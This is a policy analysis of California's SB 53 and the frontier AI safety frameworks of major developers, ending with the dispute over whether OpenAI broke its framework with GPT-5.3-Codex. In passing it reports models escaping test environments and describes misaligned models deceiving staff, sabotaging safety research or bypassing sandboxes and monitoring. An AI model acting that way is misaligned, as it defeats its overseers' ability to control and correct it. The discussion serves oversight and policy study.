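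Outsiders usually can't see whether a company ran a test it had promised, so enforcement depends heavily on people who work there. SB 53 gives new protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate colleague that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

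The July draft protected employees in general, as well as outside firms that worked on catastrophic risk. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a report for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) argues that the final wording looks broad but leaves out many job roles and circumstances.

Staff outside the safety teams have some protection under an older law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower statute covers employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. It doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often use for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It also doesn't cover an employee who reports a serious danger that breaks no law.

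Because of this last limit, a weak framework also reduces whistleblower protection. An engineer on the product team who reports that the company skipped a test promised in its framework has legal protection. If the framework never promised the test, the same engineer has no violation to report, so neither law protects them for warning the state that the model is dangerous.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the clause's many qualifications will make lawsuits slow and expensive, and that it doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages. The criticism is valid, but the clause is fairly generous to the few people it covers. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. An employee who wins can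 also recover legal fees.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the complaints to officers and directors every quarter, except to anyone a complaint accuses. This could help even where the framework is weak, because the board is more likely to learn of its safety team's concerns.

Whistleblower protections do little good if the people receiving reports can't understand them or don't act on them. Transformer reports that in a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be more distrustful than their colleagues, but a unanimous result is still a bad sign for a law that relies on employees to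 report problems.

### What a broken promise costs

A large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine.

For a company just over the $500 million threshold, the maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The leading developers earn far more. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. For a company with half of that, the maximum fine is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue.

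It is more relevant to compare the fine with what a company gains by breaking its promise. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $960 million a week. If a promised test would delay a model by a week, and the delay would cost only 1 per cent of that week's revenue, skipping the test would save more than $9 million, so a company that cared only about money would skip it and pay the fine.

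Two things could make a breach more serious for the company. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so the attorney general could try to count every skipped test separately, and twenty of them would carry fines of up to $20 million. A proven breach could also embarrass the company in front of business customers, investors and its own researchers, which may worry it more than the fine does. But both depend on the company having promised something definite, so an honest developer with a lawful but weak framework faces an expected penalty of zero.

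### The case for starting with disclosure

Defenders of SB 53 argue that California didn't know enough in 2025 to write good rules of conduct, and that the state can learn from disclosure. They don't claim that the law guarantees safe conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sums up its approach as "trust but verify". Under that approach, companies get discretion to manage risks that they understand better than anyone, and outsiders get the means to check on them.

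In its report, the working group drew a lesson from the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers likewise know the most about their models, and the working group wanted policymakers and independent experts to have that knowledge too. The comparison fits a company that hides a danger it has found better than one that avoids looking for dangers. The tobacco companies had done the research, but a developer with a minimal framework may have done too little to have much to conceal.

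*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too quickly for prescriptive rules.

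Singer and Cuéllar worked on both the Carnegie study and the working group's report, so the two aren't independent endorsements. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has moved to OpenAI. These ties are a reason to judge the argument on its merits rather than by how many supporters it has, though they don't refute it.

The argument supports disclosure in general better than it supports SB 53. Careful companies run many tests and so supply most of the evidence, while the state learns least about the companies it has most reason to worry about. Legislators can still learn something from a thin framework. If four companies describe detailed tests and a fifth offers a page of generalities, legislators will know where the next law is needed, but not how dangerous the fifth company's model is.

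SB 53 also relies much more on trust than on verification. The July draft included an audit requirement to carry out the working group's advice on third-party assessment, but lawmakers removed it. That leaves reports that companies write about themselves and whatever employees are willing to disclose. Two audit laws that Newsom signed in 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for state-approved verifiers and a register of AI auditors, but Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither requires a developer to undergo an audit.

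Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* judges the law more harshly. It rates SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale. The law gets "partial" on three (security, transparency and cooperation), "vague" on five, including safety and accountability, and "absent" on the other two. It concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

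Some of these marks have little to do with catastrophic risk. The two lowest are for not regulating areas such as intellectual property in training data and the explainability of models, which SB 53 was not meant to cover. The word "intentions" is also too dismissive, since developers must publish the results of their assessments and face fines for breaking their commitments. But the analysis is right that the law requires neither an independent audit nor proof that any safeguard works, and those omissions matter most when the framework is weak.

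Singer and colleagues treat SB 53 as a first step, and list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. It isn't obvious who would make that choice, because SB 53 gives no agency the power to write rules on what a framework must contain. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered. Unless the Legislature acts, the question will probably stay open until the attorney general sues over an answer that lacks substance and a judge has to decide what "approaches" means.

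Governor Newsom has moved away from relying on companies' own standards. When he signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Fourteen months later, his office published recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

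The announcement cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but it doesn't attribute their discovery to SB 53's reports. Supporters of "trust but verify" could still see the announcement as the plan working, with evidence leading to firmer rules. The state's first yearly summaries of critical safety incidents and whistleblower reports under the law aren't due until January 2027.

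## How developers write, tighten and loosen their own frameworks

SB 53 allows a large developer to promise very little, as long as its framework covers all ten topics. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that the leading American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) all published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it also says these frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision authority.

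### The voluntary policy and the legal document

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it also published a Frontier Compliance Framework. The new framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control over them. Anthropic treats it as its SB 53 document and calls the older policy "our voluntary safety policy".

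OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its designated framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a document it prepares under European rules. Its older Preparedness Framework, last rewritten in April 2025, stays in use, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The position of the other three companies is less clear. The overview of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't mention SB 53. The Meta and xAI frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) date from July and August 2025, before Newsom signed the law.

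Having two documents weakens the publish-and-follow duty. The fine for breaking a framework applies only to the one a company publishes under SB 53. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in its voluntary policy, the attorney general would probably have to rely on the ban on misleading statements instead, and show that the company had misled people about what it was doing. A company can therefore put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, where breaking them is less likely to lead to a fine.

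Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's voluntary policy was the stronger of the two documents, at least at first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the voluntary policy instead of the other document because the researchers found it more comprehensive. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy and removed its best-known promise, so the gap may now be smaller.

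### Five frameworks on four points

Most frameworks tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, uses this term in its comparison of the frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table shows what triggers a safeguard at each company, what the company then promises, who decides, and how the promise can change. The Anthropic row describes the company's voluntary document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The Meta and xAI rows describe the 2025 versions of those companies' frameworks.

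| Company and version | Trigger | Safeguard | Who decides | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four thresholds, covering known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, and automated research | Current protections or stronger for weapons; mostly research projects, monitoring and reports for the rest | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The board approves; the company publishes changes by the day they take effect |
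| OpenAI, May 2026 | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | "Appropriate" measures, and no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | As its processes and legal duties change |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Critical" capability levels, and lower "tracked" levels for some risks | A recommended security level or another that it judges adequate, plus measures to make deployment acceptably safe | An "appropriate governance function", in the 2025 wording | After periodic reviews |
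| Meta, July 2025 | How far a model would "uniquely" enable a listed threat scenario | No release at the high level; a halt to development at the critical level | A leadership team | As it learns from models in use |
| xAI, August 2025 | The final version dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft | Several steps that it "may" take | Unclear | xAI changed its draft without a clear explanation |

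The triggers leave a lot to judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier for weapons when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Test results inform the decision, but OpenAI says it also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outside expert could disagree with the company about the same results without showing that it broke its framework.

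OpenAI fixes one part of that test by comparing the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so competitors can't weaken the threshold by releasing something dangerous. But under the scale in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Meta stops development only when a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta's model wouldn't meet that threshold, even though it would be just as dangerous.

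The developers' promised safeguards also vary in how specific they are. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping or improving its present protections. These include classifiers (separate models that screen conversations for dangerous help), bounties for people who find ways around them, and controls against theft of the model's weights. An inspector could check this commitment by comparing this year's protections with last year's. OpenAI's description of its tiers doesn't assign a specific safeguard to any of them. Google DeepMind keeps the option of choosing specific measures when a model reaches the relevant level.

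Still, OpenAI has made commitments that it could be caught breaking. It says that covered models go through a suite of evaluations before deployment and that it documents why the remaining risk is acceptable. If it released a covered model without running those evaluations, it would break SB 53. These commitments go further than the minimal framework in the previous section, although OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

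None of these companies gives an outsider a veto. Anthropic comes closest, because its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must both approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the board to reverse management's decisions. In both cases the people with the final say still have responsibilities to the company, and no public authority has to agree.

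Anthropic's rule for publishing changes is stricter than SB 53's. The company publishes each new version of its voluntary policy, with a log of changes, on or before the day it takes effect, whereas SB 53 allows 30 days. A similar rule for the frameworks required by law would prevent companies from weakening them secretly.

### What a score can measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) is the most detailed attempt to grade these documents. The SaferAI team took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. One researcher gave the first score in each area, from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others checked the results across all 12 companies.

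Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8, and the median was 18. The benchmark is demanding. A company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so Anthropic's score is better compared with 54 than with 100. The median company could triple its score by copying those answers.

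The companies did worst on three things that a framework needs if anybody is to rely on it:

- Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that they hadn't already listed, and the others scored no more than 10 per cent.
- All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could check.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

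Governance was more encouraging in one respect, because most companies could improve fairly quickly. The best existing answers together scored 75 per cent, against a median of 20, and companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit. But the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero.

A framework's score doesn't show what the company does in practice. A careful developer with a short framework will score worse than one that makes many commitments and keeps none of them. The SaferAI team note, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

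The score also doesn't reflect how good a promised measure is. A company gets credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model, and for hiring an outside auditor even if the auditor isn't competent. Rankings also depend on which evidence is counted. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind here, but Google DeepMind got 20 per cent and Meta 5 on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts safety research and other practices. SaferAI's researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

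The graders gave lower marks for "may" than for "will". A lawyer advising a company about SB 53 would prefer "may", because a commitment worded that way is harder to break. Most of the frameworks in the study came out before the law, so it is hard to know whether the graders or the lawyers have had more influence so far.

### Promises that companies loosened

The table lists some changes that gave a company more freedom, with their dates. The Anthropic entries come from the change log in the company's policy and from Anthropic (2026), a page where the company lists its revisions and its reasons for them. The xAI and Google DeepMind entries are based on the SaferAI team's comparisons of successive versions.

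| Date | Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Comprehensive tests every three months | Every six months, or sooner after a large increase in effective computing power |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards for its most capable models | The company may adjust them if a competitor lacks comparable ones |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stronger security covers most sophisticated insiders | It excludes all sophisticated insiders |
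| August 2025 | xAI | It will notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases | It "may notify" them |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example to twice 2020–2024 rates | "Substantially accelerating" from "historical rates" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Firm commitments to delay apply only in certain competitive situations |
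| July 2026 | Anthropic | All staff with regular clearance see full risk reports | At least 200 employees see them; other cleared staff get a lightly redacted version |

Some of these changes may be sensible. Anthropic moved to testing every six months after finishing one round three days late. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed work, which is plausible. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. Few companies would volunteer a list of their own breaches. Under SB 53 a similar list could be used as evidence for a fine, so the law may discourage the disclosures that would help outsiders most.

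Other changes came shortly before or after a model release. Anthropic narrowed its security promise on 14 May 2025 and eight days later released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that security standard. It said the risks in question came mainly from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards, rather than from employees stealing the model. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version in August no longer contained them. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but the company gave outsiders little other evidence of its reasons.

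### Withdrawing the promise to pause

Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The version of 24 February 2026 replaced this commitment with a list of measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a list of more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to take alone.

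Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Two firm commitments to delay remain, both for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers the most worrying case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.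 Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the rewrite as the policy's most significant update yet. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led it replies to people who thought Anthropic had made commitments it couldn't drop, saying that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This is a fair description of the old text, but it also supports the critics of self-written frameworks. If a company can remove a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, the promise offers little protection when the public most needs it.

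SB 53 didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment. In December 2025, the company had written that the law ensures that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", including when competition intensifies. Two months later it dropped the commitment, citing competition, but did so openly, publishing a long explanation and a new text. The commitment was part of a voluntary policy, but SB 53 would also have allowed Anthropic to weaken the framework the law requires, as long as it published a justification.

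The clause on competitors in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has more conditions. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions should slow a race to the bottom, although OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

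Google DeepMind's version is looser. When deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether similarly capable public models have few mitigations, because its own release would then probably add little risk. That reasoning may be correct for any single release, but if every company follows it, one careless developer gives all the others a reason to relax their safeguards. SB 1047's comparison with competitors' protocols was meant to make weak developers catch up with their peers, whereas these clauses can lead the peers to lower their own standards.

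### Tighter processes, and how much the law explains

Companies have also tightened their frameworks. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels so that it starts assessing and mitigating some risks before they become critical. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a report, and the reviewers have needed the Trust’s approval.

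OpenAI's legal document covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. In SaferAI's assessment of the 2025 frameworks, only Google DeepMind's covered all four main risks, including this one. OpenAI most likely added manipulation because of the European code of practice, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it. The addition has little detail. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for the risk.

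A tightening that SB 53 clearly caused is harder to find. The law made Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents they might not otherwise have written, but much of the content builds on practices they already had. Anthropic's changes to its voluntary policy add reports and reviews, which make the company easier to observe, but remove a commitment to stop, which leaves it less restricted.

### Two cases in which scrutiny may have mattered

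OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August 2026. The pause alone doesn't show that a self-written framework caused it, although it looks like good evidence for such frameworks because an internal pause slows a company down and wins it few customers. OpenAI's SB 53 framework applies to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight, and its clearest rule is about deployment. Managers might have been following that framework, applying the older Preparedness Framework, or reacting to a problem that would have worried them without any written policy. To credit publication with the pause, we would need to know that a published commitment required it and that OpenAI would otherwise have continued the work.

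Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold for automated research, which a model crosses if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible major cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

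In November 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much the company's progress had accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold.

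Under the July policy, models declared past the threshold count as highly capable, so Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report on them that it redacts heavily. The two remaining commitments to delay can also apply. A company that wanted to avoid these requirements had a reason to keep finding that its models fell just short of the threshold.

The five-day gap suggests that METR's criticism influenced Anthropic, but other explanations are possible. Anthropic had the underlying data before METR did. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and companies can be sued for misleading investors about something important. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR may have changed the conclusion, sped up an announcement that was already coming, or had little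 effect.

Even on the most favourable reading, the case is evidence about outside review with access to internal data. Without that access, METR would have had the published framework's definition but not the evidence to apply it. Anthropic chose to provide the data, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A company determined to hide its progress could have refused, because SB 53 wouldn't have required it to give METR access.

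### What a strict promise costs

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why a company might prefer to promise little. A strict framework costs $100 million in tests, safeguards and delays, and the company has a 20 per cent chance of breaching it. A weak framework costs $20 million, and the chance of a breach is 5 per cent. In either case, a breach consists of ten violations with a penalty of $1 million each, and the attorney general has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it.

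| | Strict framework | Weak framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of tests, safeguards and delays | $100 million | $20 million |
| Expected fines | 20% × 50% × $10 million = $1 million | 5% × 50% × $10 million = $0.25 million |
| Total expected cost | $101 million | $20.25 million |

The strict framework must therefore bring in more than $80.75 million in trust, sales or staff to be worth adopting. Fines account for less than 1 per cent of that gap. Raising them to $10 million per violation would widen the gap to $87.5 million, because a company that promises more can be fined for breaking more promises. Larger fines would encourage a company to keep the promises it has made, but also to make fewer.

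A fine for having an inadequate framework would have the opposite effect. With the same 50 per cent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $161.5 million to close the original gap, far above the $20 million maximum in the earlier example under SB 1047. The bill's power to block a release would have mattered much more to a large company than its fines.

But a company that would run the strict tests anyway already spends the $100 million, so promising them in public adds only about $0.75 million in expected fines. Even a small gain in reputation could justify that. This may be why careful companies can support SB 53 without much sacrifice, while a company that doesn't want to run the tests has almost no reason to promise them.

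Business customers could most easily supply the missing $80.75 million. If half of each extra dollar in sales were profit, the company would need $161.5 million of extra sales. That is about 0.3 per cent of sales for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but 32 per cent for one just above SB 53's $500 million threshold. So the incentive is weakest for the smallest companies that have to write a framework. Customers also care most about whether a model works and keeps their data safe.

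Investors have a more direct interest in preventing rare disasters, since one could wipe out the value of their shares. But they can lose no more than they invested, however many people a disaster harms, and they may worry more about a delay to a popular model.

Employees may be the most promising audience. Frontier companies compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom understand the frameworks and care a great deal about safety. If losing a senior researcher cost a company $5 million, a strict framework would pay for itself if it kept 17 who would otherwise leave. But companies that hire people who care less about catastrophic risk won't face that pressure, and they are also the most likely to write weak frameworks.

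Rival developers could reward a strict framework by matching it, but only if it is precise enough to match. Anthropic, for example, has committed to keeping up with careful competitors if there is strong evidence that they are careful, and a precise framework could provide some of that evidence.

All these audiences need a way to tell a strict framework from a weak one. The SaferAI team reviewed more than 100 pages of company documents and wrote over 100,000 words to explain their scores, work that few customers or investors would do themselves. Scorecards make the comparison easier, but a customer choosing between scores of 34 and 33 per cent has little reason to pay either company more.

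## The complaint that OpenAI broke its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Within five days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the new law. The group based its accusation on two documents that OpenAI had published, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards.

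GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. Under the framework, a High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI wasn't sure the model could do this, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

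A High rating calls for safeguards against misuse by criminals, and OpenAI had them. It monitored conversations and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI also delayed full access for developers and limited the riskiest uses to vetted security professionals.

The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards against misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. Such a model could do harm inside OpenAI even if nobody outside the company used it, so the framework requires these safeguards for large-scale internal use.

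### The clause and OpenAI's reading of it

A table in the framework lists the threshold, associated risk and safeguards for each dangerous capability. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". It attaches no other condition.

The adjacent risk column has two paragraphs. The first is about malicious hacking. The second, which begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", is about the danger that a model able to bypass OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's control of every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack requires, without human direction.

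In the system card, OpenAI applied the condition in the risk column to the safeguards as well. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High model needed misalignment safeguards when used internally. It said it had meant that a model needs them when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so on this reading the model didn't need the safeguards.

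In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. The spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", citing proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them first. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side, adds that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former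 OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also found the wording unambiguous.

### Which reading fits the framework better

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. Under the framework, staff choose safeguards by working out how the risk could arise in a particular deployment. If a misaligned model is dangerous only when it can act alone for long periods, it makes sense to require the safeguards only then. At least one careful reader was also slightly unsure about the clause well before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's commentary from April 2025, said that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

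Another passage supports the Midas Project less than it seems to. In a separate table, the entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is High in any tracked category, which on its own could cover every High model. But a neighbouring entry, on models that undermine their safeguards, opens with the same words and then refers to "the discovered capability". This suggests that these responses apply only once testers have found the relevant capability.

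The case against OpenAI's reading is stronger. The safeguards column limits some requirements with conditions such as "for external deployment". OpenAI could have limited this one to autonomous models in the same way, but didn't. An appendix also lists several ways to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". To rely on it, OpenAI needs evaluations showing that the model can't act autonomously in the way the framework is meant to guard against.

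In the table of tracked capabilities, only the High cybersecurity entry refers to that appendix. If the entry applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI could never satisfy it with the first item on the appendix's list, which is proof that the model lacks autonomy. The framework makes more sense if OpenAI must always address misalignment in a High model and can use that proof to do so. The appendix calls its examples illustrative, so this argument isn't conclusive, but this reading explains why the framework includes both passages.

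The two readings lead to different results in only one situation, as the table shows.

| What OpenAI's tests show | If every High model needs the safeguards | If only autonomous High models need them |
|---|---|---|
| The model has long-range autonomy | OpenAI must have other safeguards | OpenAI must have safeguards |
| The model lacks it | OpenAI can rely on that finding | OpenAI needs no safeguards |
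| The tests can't settle it | OpenAI must have other safeguards | OpenAI needs none, as it applied the rule |

GPT-5.3-Codex belonged in the last row. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of tasks done through a computer's command line.

### How autonomous was the model?

The system card contains evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 per cent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks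 for completing tasks autonomously.

However, the model failed the hardest scenarios, which involved evading a network's defences. It also failed every multi-stage attack that the security company Irregular asked it to plan and carry out under realistic constraints. In some of Irregular's other tests, it stopped early to ask for hints, against its instructions, or gave up.

None of this proves that the model had long-range autonomy, but OpenAI was more cautious when uncertain about hacking than when uncertain about autonomy. It rated the model High because it could not "rule out" that the model could automate a complete cyberattack, but it left out the misalignment safeguards because it did "not yet have evidence" of long-range autonomy. The two abilities overlap heavily, since the framework's own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction. If OpenAI had been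 as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

OpenAI did monitor the model whenever employees used Codex through standard tools, but it reviewed the model's actions afterwards, so it couldn't stop them. The company conceded that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a report on internal deployment risks, but believed it showed that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. The framework accepts good evidence of a model's values as another way to meet the requirement, but OpenAI didn't claim to have met it that way.

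### What the attorney general would have to prove

To fine OpenAI for breaking its framework, the attorney general would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 required it to follow. That was probably true in February. OpenAI didn't publish its separate Frontier Governance Framework until May, and in its reported replies it disputed the meaning of the clause but not whether the law covered the document.

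The state would then need to prove that OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex internally on a large scale (a term the framework doesn't define) and that the required safeguards were missing. The system card would help prove both, because in it OpenAI describes a large monitoring system for internal use and admits that system's main weakness.

The case would therefore probably depend on what the clause means. SB 53 doesn't specify whether an unclear promise should be read for or against the developer that made it, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

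Section 1654 of California's Civil Code requires courts to resolve any remaining uncertainty in a contract against the party that caused it, such as the drafter. Suppose a landlord drafts a lease that requires him to repair a broken boiler within two days, and an introductory paragraph explains that tenants suffer most from broken boilers in winter. The boiler fails in May, and the landlord says the promise was meant only for winter. The tenant would have a good case, because the landlord could easily have put that condition in the promise. Courts also give little weight to what one party privately meant, so OpenAI's "intended meaning" would count for less than what a reasonable reader would have understood.

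The comparison has limits. Courts read unclear terms against the drafter mainly as a last resort, when context and purpose don't settle the meaning. A safety framework also isn't an agreement with anybody, and judges may hesitate to impose SB 53's penalties on a company that had no clear notice of its duty. But people usually deserve the benefit of the doubt when they had to guess the meaning of an unclear rule the government wrote, whereas OpenAI wrote this clause itself and could have rewritten it at any time.

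If courts always accepted the developer's reading, they would reward vague drafting, because a company could make a promise that looks strict and say after a complaint that it had meant less. Always taking the strictest reading would encourage clearer promises, though some companies would make them clearer by promising less. A sensible middle course is to use the meaning an informed outsider would have understood before the dispute. The Midas Project has the better case on that test, though OpenAI could cite the word "probably" in the 2025 commentary in its defense.

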